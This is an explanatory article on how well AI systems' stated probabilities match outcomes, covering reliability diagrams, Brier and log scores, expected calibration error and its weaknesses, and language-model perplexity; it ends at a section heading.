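# Calibration of AI predictions against data and outcomes, and what it shows

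## What it means for a prediction to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster gives match how often the forecasts come true. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 80%. If about 80 answers are right, the system is well calibrated on those questions. If only 62 are right, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points, and anyone who relied on the 80% faced nearly twice the risk of error they expected.

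Many AI systems give probabilities. A spam filter gives each email a probability of being junk. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a percentage when a user asks how sure it is, and people now use such models to estimate the chances of election results and wars. In each case, someone can later compare the probability with what turned out to be true.

### The definition

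A probabilistic prediction is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a claim that will prove true or false. The outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Write X for the case at hand (an email, a question, tomorrow's weather), f(X) for the probability that the system gives it, and Y for the outcome. The system is calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

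A system is calibrated if, of all the cases to which it gives the probability p, a share p come true. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) states the condition in this form for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration error, credits the idea to work by Dawid in 1982 and Bröcker in 2009. The condition applies only to values of p that the system gives, so a system that answers 30% to everything is calibrated if 30% of all cases come true.

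Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a single prediction can match its outcome exactly only if it is perfectly accurate. Silva Filho's survey quotes the Met Office, the UK's weather service, as saying that one dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, and that only a long run of dry days after such forecasts can. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the hypothetical example of a judge who assigns 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 are true, far too few to blame on bad luck.

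A gap between confidence and accuracy is stronger evidence of miscalibration when it comes from more predictions. If the system in the opening example were calibrated and its answers independent, the number of right answers would vary around 80 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. A result of 62 is four and a half standard deviations below 80, which would almost never happen by chance. Three right out of five at 80% confidence is a gap of similar size, but it is very weak evidence, because a calibrated system would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

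When a question has several possible answers, calibration can be defined strictly or loosely. The strict definition applies to the whole list of probabilities, so among all questions where a system gives "70% A, 10% B, 20% C", the correct answer must be A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. The looser definition, often called confidence calibration, applies only to the probability of the answer the system rates most likely, and is commonly used in tests of language models.

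### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a researcher collects many predictions whose answers are known or soon will be, and sorts them into ranges, such as 0.60 to 0.69. The researcher then plots the share that came true in each range on the vertical axis against the average prediction in that range on the horizontal axis. The diagonal represents perfect calibration. The system in the opening example has a single point, at 0.80 across and 0.62 up, well below the diagonal.

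The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues reproduces 123 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained 8 times, or 53%. This point is above the diagonal on a calibration plot because it rained more often than forecast. The width of the ranges affects the pattern a reader sees. With five ranges instead of ten, Hallenbeck's higher forecasts still appear about 10 points too low, but using only two ranges hides most of the pattern.

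In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its probability of finding a proof or counterexample for each. The model then attempted them. After the researchers removed unclear and already settled problems, 87 remained.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
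|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Each row is one point on a reliability diagram, and all five lie far below the diagonal. The left half of the diagram is empty because the model kept only problems to which it gave at least 50%. The last row is a single conjecture and can be ignored. The row above it has only eight, so one more solution would have raised its point by 12.5 percentage points. To avoid mistaking chance variation for miscalibration, analysts can draw a consistency band around the diagonal. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses a band that covers 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce by chance, and counts only the parts of a curve outside it as evidence of miscalibration.

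Overconfidence looks different on a calibration plot depending on what the probability describes. When it is a system's confidence in its own answer, overconfidence puts the points below the diagonal. When it is the probability of an event such as rain, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, overconfident forecasts are too extreme, so the curve runs above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Lichtenstein's review reports this pattern in 4,138 rain forecasts that Root published in 1962. Underconfident forecasts are instead too close to the middle.

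### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which was 62 out of 100 in the opening example. Calibration is how well the probabilities match that share, so a confidence of 62% on every answer would have been perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate true cases from false ones. A system that gives 70% to every true statement and 60% to every false one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

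Two systems can be about equally accurate but very differently calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to give the probability that the guess was within a set number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probabilities from US life tables. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8%, with an average stated confidence of 53.4%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0%, with an average stated confidence of 79.8%.

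Predictions can also discriminate between outcomes without being calibrated, as they did for the conjectures. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, against 50% for chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use such ratings to decide what to try first without believing any of them as a probability. But the ranking is less secure than it looks, because there were only nine successes, and Khaitan and colleagues note that single arguments settled whole groups of linked problems.

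The reverse combination is easy to produce. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) considers ten occasions on which it rains three times. A forecaster with no skill at telling one occasion from another does best to put down 0.3 every time. That forecaster is calibrated and has no discrimination at all. (Whether such a forecaster knows anything about the weather is a separate dispute.)

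### Where the check comes from

All of this requires external feedback, meaning a check on the prediction from outside the system. AI systems have three main sources of it.

Held-out data are data that developers exclude from training and use only for testing. For a language model, this can be text it has not seen, with the actual next word as the answer to each prediction. A computer can score millions of these predictions quickly and with hardly any human labour. The main weakness is that the test text may not be independent of the training text, since it usually comes from the same kinds of source and copies of a passage can easily end up in both.

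An answer key takes more work because somebody has to write it. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand, confirmed the mathematical answers by direct computation and the others against primary sources, and kept the set private. Once the key exists, marking is almost instant. Public keys are less independent because models may have been trained on them. Michael and colleagues suspect this happened with SciQ, a public set of science questions that they used. Questions can also be faulty. In the conjecture study, two of the model's answers were correct only because the list had left out a condition from the problem, so the researchers excluded both.

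Real events are the slowest source of outcomes for checking predictions, and the most independent. When a system forecasts next year's election, the answer can't leak because nobody has it yet. The main drawback is the wait, and a year's wait for one election yields one outcome. The question must also be worded precisely enough to settle. Weather is unusual in that new outcomes arrive every day. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* points out that meteorology has very large sets of evaluated forecasts as a result.

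Predictions about open conjectures are hard to score because there is no answer key and no set date when the answer will be known. Khaitan's team relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, as an external check. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind, so the team used language models to judge that.

Internal checks test whether a model's answers are consistent, so they don't require knowing the correct answer. One can put the same question to a model ten times and count how often the answers agree, or check whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. ffrench-Constant and colleagues list agreement among repeated answers as one established way to estimate a model's uncertainty. Agreement is often informative, but a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. The conjecture study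 illustrates the difference between consistency and correctness. While drawing up its list, the model described five conjectures as open that published work had already resolved. A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, and who learns every outcome before the next forecast, always expects to be calibrated, according to the theorems that Lichtenstein (1982) reviews in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, but only the outcomes can confirm that expectation.

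### How a language model comes to give probabilities

Developers train a language model in two stages. They start with an enormous body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that does come next. After a very large number of these steps, the model predicts text well. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers, human ratings of the model's own answers, or automatic rewards, such as for reaching the right result in a mathematics problem. The model is now trained to give answers that earn approval or reward, which need not be the most likely continuation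 of a text. Michael's group suggests that if people prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may teach a model to report more confidence.

A language model has two sorts of probability, and anyone testing its calibration has to say which one they are testing. The model computes token probabilities as it writes. Its stated confidence is text it generates, such as "80%", when someone asks how sure it is. The two differ in how often they are round numbers. In the life-expectancy test, the non-reasoning chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, much as people do, whereas fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael's group examined were multiples of 5%.

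### Weather forecasters and overconfident people

Checking probabilities against outcomes developed in weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. Of the "almost certain" ones, 98.5% came true, as did 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they thought. In the same paper he compared stated and observed frequencies of rain over 85 forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his probability scale.

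Psychologists then ran the same comparison on other people and found them less well calibrated. A 1976 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues reported overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. Weather forecasters did far better. In US records from 1967 and 1968, their rain forecasts for the nearest period were off by an average of 3 percentage points. Lichtenstein and colleagues tentatively attributed this to years of daily practice with probabilities. A small 1958 experiment by Adams and Adams is consistent with this explanation. Over five sessions, 14 people who saw their own calibration results after each session cut their error by 48% on average, while the error of six people who didn't see their results grew by 36%.

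Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are", because usefulness depends too on how often the forecaster gives a high or low probability. People may also take an AI system's good calibration record as evidence that it knows its subject, that it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, or that its 80% predictions will still come true 80% of the time on questions nobody has checked. Which of these claims does the record support?

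## How probability forecasts are scored

Researchers compare forecasters by scoring each forecast against its outcome and averaging the scores. The two standard scores are the Brier score and the log score. Both depend on calibration and discrimination, so neither alone shows how well calibrated a forecaster is. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration, but it is hard to estimate well.

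### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 or 0):

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes". That doubles the score on yes-or-no questions, so scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

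The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, since the forecaster gave that outcome only a 20% chance. The average log score over the tokens of a text is called log-perplexity, and it is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts.

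The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The table gives the penalty under each score when the forecast event does not happen.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

A forecaster who says 99.9% expects to be wrong once in a thousand times, compared with once in ten for one who says 90%. Yet the Brier penalty for a mistake is less than a quarter higher at 99.9% than at 90%, while the log penalty is three times as high.

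*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the score is untrustworthy for rare events. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.1125, so the 0% forecast gets the better (lower) score. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, uses the same example but still considers the score a reliable relative measure of overall performance. The 0% forecast does better because the expected penalty for an error depends only on its squared size, and 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. The log score reverses the result, with an expected penalty of 0.40 for the 25% forecast and an infinite one for the 0% forecast.

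The objection is strong when missing a rare event, such as a reactor failure, would be disastrous. The log score also has a drawback, because one confident mistake can outweigh thousands of good forecasts. A single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the average infinite. To keep the average finite, testers have to limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%, and the choice of range affects the result.

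The log and Brier scores also differ on questions with more than two possible answers. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposal for testing AI forecasters on prediction markets, note that the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose the answer is A. A forecast of 70% A, 10% B and 20% C has the same log score as one of 70% A, 30% B and 0% C. In Brier's original version, where lower is better, the scores are 0.14 and 0.18, because putting the remaining 30% on a single wrong answer is penalized more than splitting it between two.

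### Why forecasters should report what they believe

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the cost is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the cost is p². The expected cost is

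q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the reported p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so every other report has a worse expected score. For the log score, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero only at p = q, so the log score is also proper.

A small change can make a scoring rule improper. Suppose a tester scores forecasts by the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of the squared difference. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30. Forecasters trying to minimize their penalty would therefore report 100% for every event they consider more than 50% likely.

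A forecaster who knows the exact probability q of an event still has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. No single Brier score therefore counts as good for all events. Hoessly points out that a score of 0 requires every forecast to be either 0% or 100% and correct, which in medicine more likely means an error in the analysis than a perfect model.

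This also makes it risky to compare Brier scores between sets of questions. Hoessly fitted models of smoking and osteoporosis to US health survey data, treated the fitted risks as the true ones and simulated outcomes from them. About 26% of the people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. Smoking predictions that exactly matched the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.168. Osteoporosis predictions that were all 10 percentage points too high scored much better, at 0.064.

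Comparing scores across populations can mislead even when the base rates match. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the true risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points had a median score of 0.179. Perfect predictions scored worse, at 0.200, in a population whose risks also averaged 50% but were bunched closer to the middle. Researchers can't observe the true risks in real data, so they couldn't tell from the two scores alone which predictions were perfect.

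Chance can also make perfect predictions hard to distinguish from flawed ones. With evenly spread risks and 300 cases, 95% of the simulated scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190 for perfect predictions, and between 0.156 and 0.203 for predictions with random errors. These ranges overlap heavily, although scoring both sets of predictions on the same cases would remove much of the noise from the comparison.

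### Splitting the Brier score into parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three terms, one of which measures calibration. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities. Group k contains the nₖ cases that received the probability pₖ, and the event happened in a share oₖ of them. The overall base rate is ō. Within one group, the algebra of the last proof applies with oₖ in place of q, so the average cost in the group is

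(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The Brier score is the average of this over the groups, each weighted by its share of the cases, nₖ/N. The weighted average of oₖ is ō. The weighted average of oₖ² is ō² plus the variance of the oₖ around ō. The oₖ(1 − oₖ) part therefore averages to ō(1 − ō) minus that variance, which gives

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses this form of the decomposition, in which the terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, so a lower value is better despite the name, and 0 means perfect calibration. Resolution, a measure of discrimination, is how far each group's observed frequency is from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. The formula is exact when all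 forecasts in a group are identical, and approximate when a group covers a range such as 60% to 69%.

To see how the terms combine, suppose it rains on 10% of days in the dry half of the year and on 50% of days in the wet half, so the base rate is 30%. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B knows both rates and says 10% in the dry season and 50% in the wet season. Forecaster C also knows which season is which but exaggerates the difference, saying 0% and 70%.

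| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C: 0% and 70% | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

C's forecasts are off by 10 points in one season and 20 in the other, so its reliability is the average of 0.1² and 0.2², which is 0.025. Resolution is 0.04 for both B and C because each season's rain frequency is 20 points from the base rate. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better score. C also scores better than A, even though it is less well calibrated.

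Forecasters B and C also have the same AUROC, 0.74, while A's is 0.5. AUROC is the random-pair comparison applied to the conjectures earlier. It measures how often a random case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a random case in which it didn't, with ties counted as half. Only the order of the forecasts affects AUROC, so C's exaggeration doesn't change it.

Researchers often convert a Brier score into a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to that of a simple reference forecast. The reference is usually the base rate, which is also A's forecast, so A has a skill score of 0. C has a skill score of 0.07 and B has 0.19, meaning that B's Brier score is 19% lower than the reference score. Skill scores make results from different question sets somewhat easier to compare, though the maximum of 1 is out of reach when the events are partly random.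 The reference can also be a forecast that is harder to beat, such as a market price. The skill score is not strictly proper, but this matters little in large samples.

### Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean that forecasts are well calibrated, as forecasters A and C show, but the score is commonly misread as a calibration score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes lower scores as meaning that a model is well calibrated, a claim Hoessly lists among five misconceptions about the score.

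One of Hoessly's simulations shows that two sets of predictions can have the same Brier score even when they differ in calibration. True risks were again spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One set of predictions was always 10 percentage points too high, and the other was 10 points too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176. The predictions with random errors are close to calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, because cases forecast at 60%, for example, are an even mix of true 50% and 70% risks. Their errors worsen the score by weakening discrimination.

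If a system's discrimination stays the same, any fall in its Brier score on the same cases must come from better calibration. Recalibration leaves discrimination unchanged when it never maps two different old probabilities to the same new one. For example, replacing C's 0% with 10% and its 70% with 50% turns C into B, and the Brier score falls from 0.195 to 0.17 entirely because of the reliability term.

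The choice of score can also change which forecaster ranks higher. C's average log score is infinite because C forecasts a 0% chance of rain in the dry season, when it sometimes rains. If C forecasts 1% instead, its log score is 0.625, slightly worse than A's 0.611, but its Brier score of 0.194 is still better than A's 0.21.

Calibration is worth measuring separately because people act on forecasts by comparing them with their own thresholds. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the example of someone who assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 0.9 to being caught in the rain without one. If this person knew the true chance of rain, the best rule would be to carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. The same rule is best with any calibrated forecast, if the person has no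 other information.

The rule can increase losses when the forecast is miscalibrated. Suppose being rained on costs the organiser of an outdoor event 1 and cancelling costs 0.6, so that cancelling is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 60%. An organiser who follows A never cancels and loses 0.30 a day on average. One who follows C cancels every day in the wet season and loses 0.35. A is therefore more useful to this organiser, even though it has a worse Brier score and its forecasts ignore the season.

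### Expected calibration error

ECE is the most common measure of calibration in machine learning. Researchers calculate it in three steps:

1. Group the predictions as for a reliability diagram, usually into ten or fifteen ranges of equal width.
2. In each group, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of predictions that came true, ignoring its sign.
3. Average the differences, weighting each group by its number of predictions.

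In the notation above, with pₖ now the average confidence in a group,

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − oₖ|

In the conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues, stated probability exceeded the share solved by 47.7, 56.8, 54.8, 45.0 and 90.0 points in five groups of 42, 19, 17, 8 and 1 conjectures. Weighting these gaps by group size gives an average of about 51 points, or an ECE of 0.51. Because every gap has the same sign, this equals the average stated probability of 61.7% minus the 10.3% of conjectures that the model solved.

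Forecasters A and B both have an ECE of 0, and C has 0.15. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can give a model a deceptively low ECE on an easy test. If a model gets 95% of the questions right and assigns 96% confidence to every answer, its ECE is 0.01, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

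### Why ECE is unreliable

The value of ECE depends on how researchers group the predictions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calculates it for the same set of predictions under five grouping rules, and the results range from 0.133 to 0.156. Both recalibration methods that the paper tests beat the original confidences under every rule, and their ranking did not change. But in two earlier studies cited in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022), changing the number of groups changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

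A language model's expected calibration error (ECE) is especially sensitive to how answers are grouped when the model states its confidence in round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, differed by about 13% of its value between ten and twenty groups. The model mostly stated confidences of 90, 95 or 100, so a small change in a group boundary moved many answers to another group.

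Grouping predictions into wide ranges of confidence can hide errors. Suppose a group covering 60% to 70% contains 50 predictions at 61%, of which 75% come true in the long run, and 50 at 69%, of which 55% do. The average confidence and average frequency are both 65%, so the group looks perfectly calibrated even though every prediction in it is off by 14 points. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that the calibration error measured with groups is never higher than the true error, and that in the worst case grouping hides almost all of it. They tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 pictures. With 15 groups, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer groups showed it to be at least twice that.

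Using more groups creates the opposite problem, because each group then contains fewer predictions. If a perfectly calibrated system makes 25 predictions at 80%, the number of correct ones varies around 20 with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2, or 8 percentage points. The average gap between the system's accuracy and 80%, ignoring its sign, is 6.3 points. ECE also ignores the sign of each gap, so a group that came out too high can't cancel one that came out too low. A perfectly calibrated system with 25 predictions at around 80% in each group will therefore have an ECE of about 0.06 on average.

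Halving this bias takes four times as many predictions, so a group of 100 predictions at 80% still has an expected gap of 3.2 points. An ECE of 0.06 from a few hundred questions may be due entirely to chance, so it doesn't prove miscalibration. If two equally well calibrated systems take tests of different lengths, the one with the shorter test will tend to look worse.

ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the forecasts, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common cases, a and b, where the event never happens in a and always happens in b. A system that forecasts 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, since half of its 50% forecasts come true. If it instead forecasts 49.9% for a and 50.1% for b, its ECE is 0.499, because none of the 49.9% forecasts come true and all of the 50.1% forecasts do. With equal-width groups, the measured ECE is close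 to 0 if the number of groups is odd, because both forecasts fall in the middle group, and close to 0.5 if it is even, because a boundary separates them.

The example is artificial, but the situation is fairly common. A neural network may give a slightly different probability for nearly every input, so identical forecasts are rare. Błasiok and colleagues argue that the exact ECE is then likely to greatly overstate how far the system is from calibration, and that no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general.

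### Better ways to measure calibration error

One remedy is to subtract the bias. For this it is easier to work with squared gaps, as in the reliability term. In a group of nₖ predictions, chance adds an average of oₖ(1 − oₖ)/nₖ to the squared gap, where oₖ is here the true frequency. The debiased estimate that Kumar and colleagues analyse, which meteorologists had proposed earlier, subtracts an estimate of this amount from each group, using the observed frequency:

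(pₖ − oₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

If 22 of the 25 predictions at 80% come true, the raw squared gap is 0.08² = 0.0064 and the debiased one is 0.0020. If exactly 20 come true, the raw gap is 0 and the debiased one is −0.0067. Some debiased values have to be negative because they average zero for a perfectly calibrated system. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of groups when researchers use the raw estimate, but only with the square root of that number when they use the debiased one. Going from one group to 100 therefore takes about 100 times as many predictions with the raw estimate and about 10 times as many with the debiased one. For the absolute gaps used in ordinary ECE, they offer only a heuristic version of the correction.

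The choice of groups can reduce the bias further. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compares several methods on simulated data with a known calibration error. Groups with equal numbers of predictions produced consistently less bias than groups of equal width, which tend to put most of a confident classifier's predictions into the top group. A method called ECE-sweep did better still, with an average bias about a third smaller than the debiased estimate's. It adds groups as long as accuracy rises from each group to the next, and stops when some groups have too few predictions to keep that order. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which a tester might want to check.

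None of this prevents the jumps, so Błasiok and colleagues start from a different definition, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example of the two cases, moving each forecast by 0.1 percentage points to 50% would do this, so the distance is at most 0.001, while the ECE is 0.499. The small distance fits the common-sense view that the system was almost calibrated.

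The distance is hard to measure in practice because it depends on the cases themselves, and testers usually have only the forecasts and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure based on these alone can, at best, narrow the distance to a range between some value and roughly its square root. A true distance of 0.01 might then be indistinguishable from one of 0.1, up to constant factors. They also identify three measures that work reasonably well within this limit, of which smooth calibration error is perhaps the easiest to picture.

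ECE equals the most that a gambler could win on average by betting against the forecasts, choosing a separate stake of up to 1 on or against the event for each stated probability. Suppose half the forecasts are 49.9% and the event never happens, and the other half are 50.1% and it always does. The gambler stakes 1 against the event at 49.9% and 1 on it at 50.1%, and wins 0.499 on average. Smooth calibration error adds the restriction that the stake may change no faster than the forecast does. The two stakes can then differ by only 0.002, and the best average win is about 0.0005.

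Błasiok and colleagues recommend that anyone who keeps the groups shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average group width to the result. The sum is an upper bound on the distance. With ten groups this adds 0.1, which is more than many reported calibration errors, so the bound is informative only with narrow groups and plenty of data. Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a calibration measure: a low value means the forecasts are safe to act on, people can estimate it efficiently, tiny changes in the forecasts barely change it, and it extends beyond yes-or-no questions. ECE has only the first property and smooth calibration error has the first three, and Gopalan and Hu know of no measure with all four.

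Researchers can add a confidence interval to any measure to show how much it might vary by chance. The common method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. It does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some cases are related, the computer should draw them as a group. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of language models marking students' answers, resamples whole students because several answers from one student are not independent evidence.

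A bootstrap interval reflects the noise in an ECE estimate but doesn't correct its bias. Resampling repeats some cases, which makes the new samples even noisier than the original, so the recalculated values tend to be too high. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such intervals for a smoothed version of ECE may not even contain the reported estimate. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead uses a debiased estimate of the squared error and proves that, with enough data, this estimate follows a bell curve, from which one can calculate an interval directly.

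### What researchers report in practice

Many papers on calibration acknowledge the faults of ECE and use it anyway. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) notes that ECE is still widely used although several papers argue against it, and wonders whether it is good enough for most purposes. The fact-checking paper lists ECE's faults but still reports it because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it as a baseline.

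Most developers of large language models don't report calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports for nine recent models or model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration result, although OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 did. The paper describes its review as an illustration rather than a full survey. The omission is still striking because calibration would be easy to add. Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so a developer would only need to record a confidence for each answer as well.

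Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to report calibration alongside accuracy. Their remarks on ECE imply that if it were the only calibration measure reported, developers could do well by having a model claim the same confidence on every question. Adding a Brier score would let readers detect this, as long as they know the base rate and can work out what a constant forecast would have scored.

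*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports both the Brier score and ECE, and uses the Brier score to choose between methods when the two disagree. That is a reasonable way to choose a method, but the chosen method may score better because it discriminates better, as C does against A. The paper also records its software versions, because rerunning part of the analysis with a newer version of a standard library changed some calibration errors by as much as 0.23.

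To interpret a calibration result, a reader needs the number of cases, the base rate, the grouping rule and the number of predictions in each group. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026), which compares the probabilities that language models state with measured results, provides nearly all of this. It reports that three of the nine groups used for one system held fewer than 30 predictions each, and it calculates its intervals by resampling whole runs of the experiment. A report on language models must also name the type of confidence, because token probabilities can be well calibrated when stated confidence is not, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress.

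## Scoring language models on text they have not seen

Log-perplexity, the average log score per token, is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts held-out text. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln q(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity itself is e raised to this number.

The average probability per token is e raised to the negative of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to about 37% per token and one of 0.76 to about 47%. This average is a geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down sharply. If a model gives 90% to one token and 10% to the next, the geometric mean is 30%, while the arithmetic mean is 50%. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice for this loss. With logarithms to base 2, the same two log-perplexities would correspond to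 50% and 59%.

The score per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model cuts a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and gets a total penalty of 99. Its log-perplexity is 0.99. If another model predicts the whole passage equally well but cuts it into 80 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.24. Converting the total penalty to bits and dividing by the length in bytes gives 0.36 bits per byte for both models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* reports its results on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics in bits per byte.

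### The text's own unpredictability

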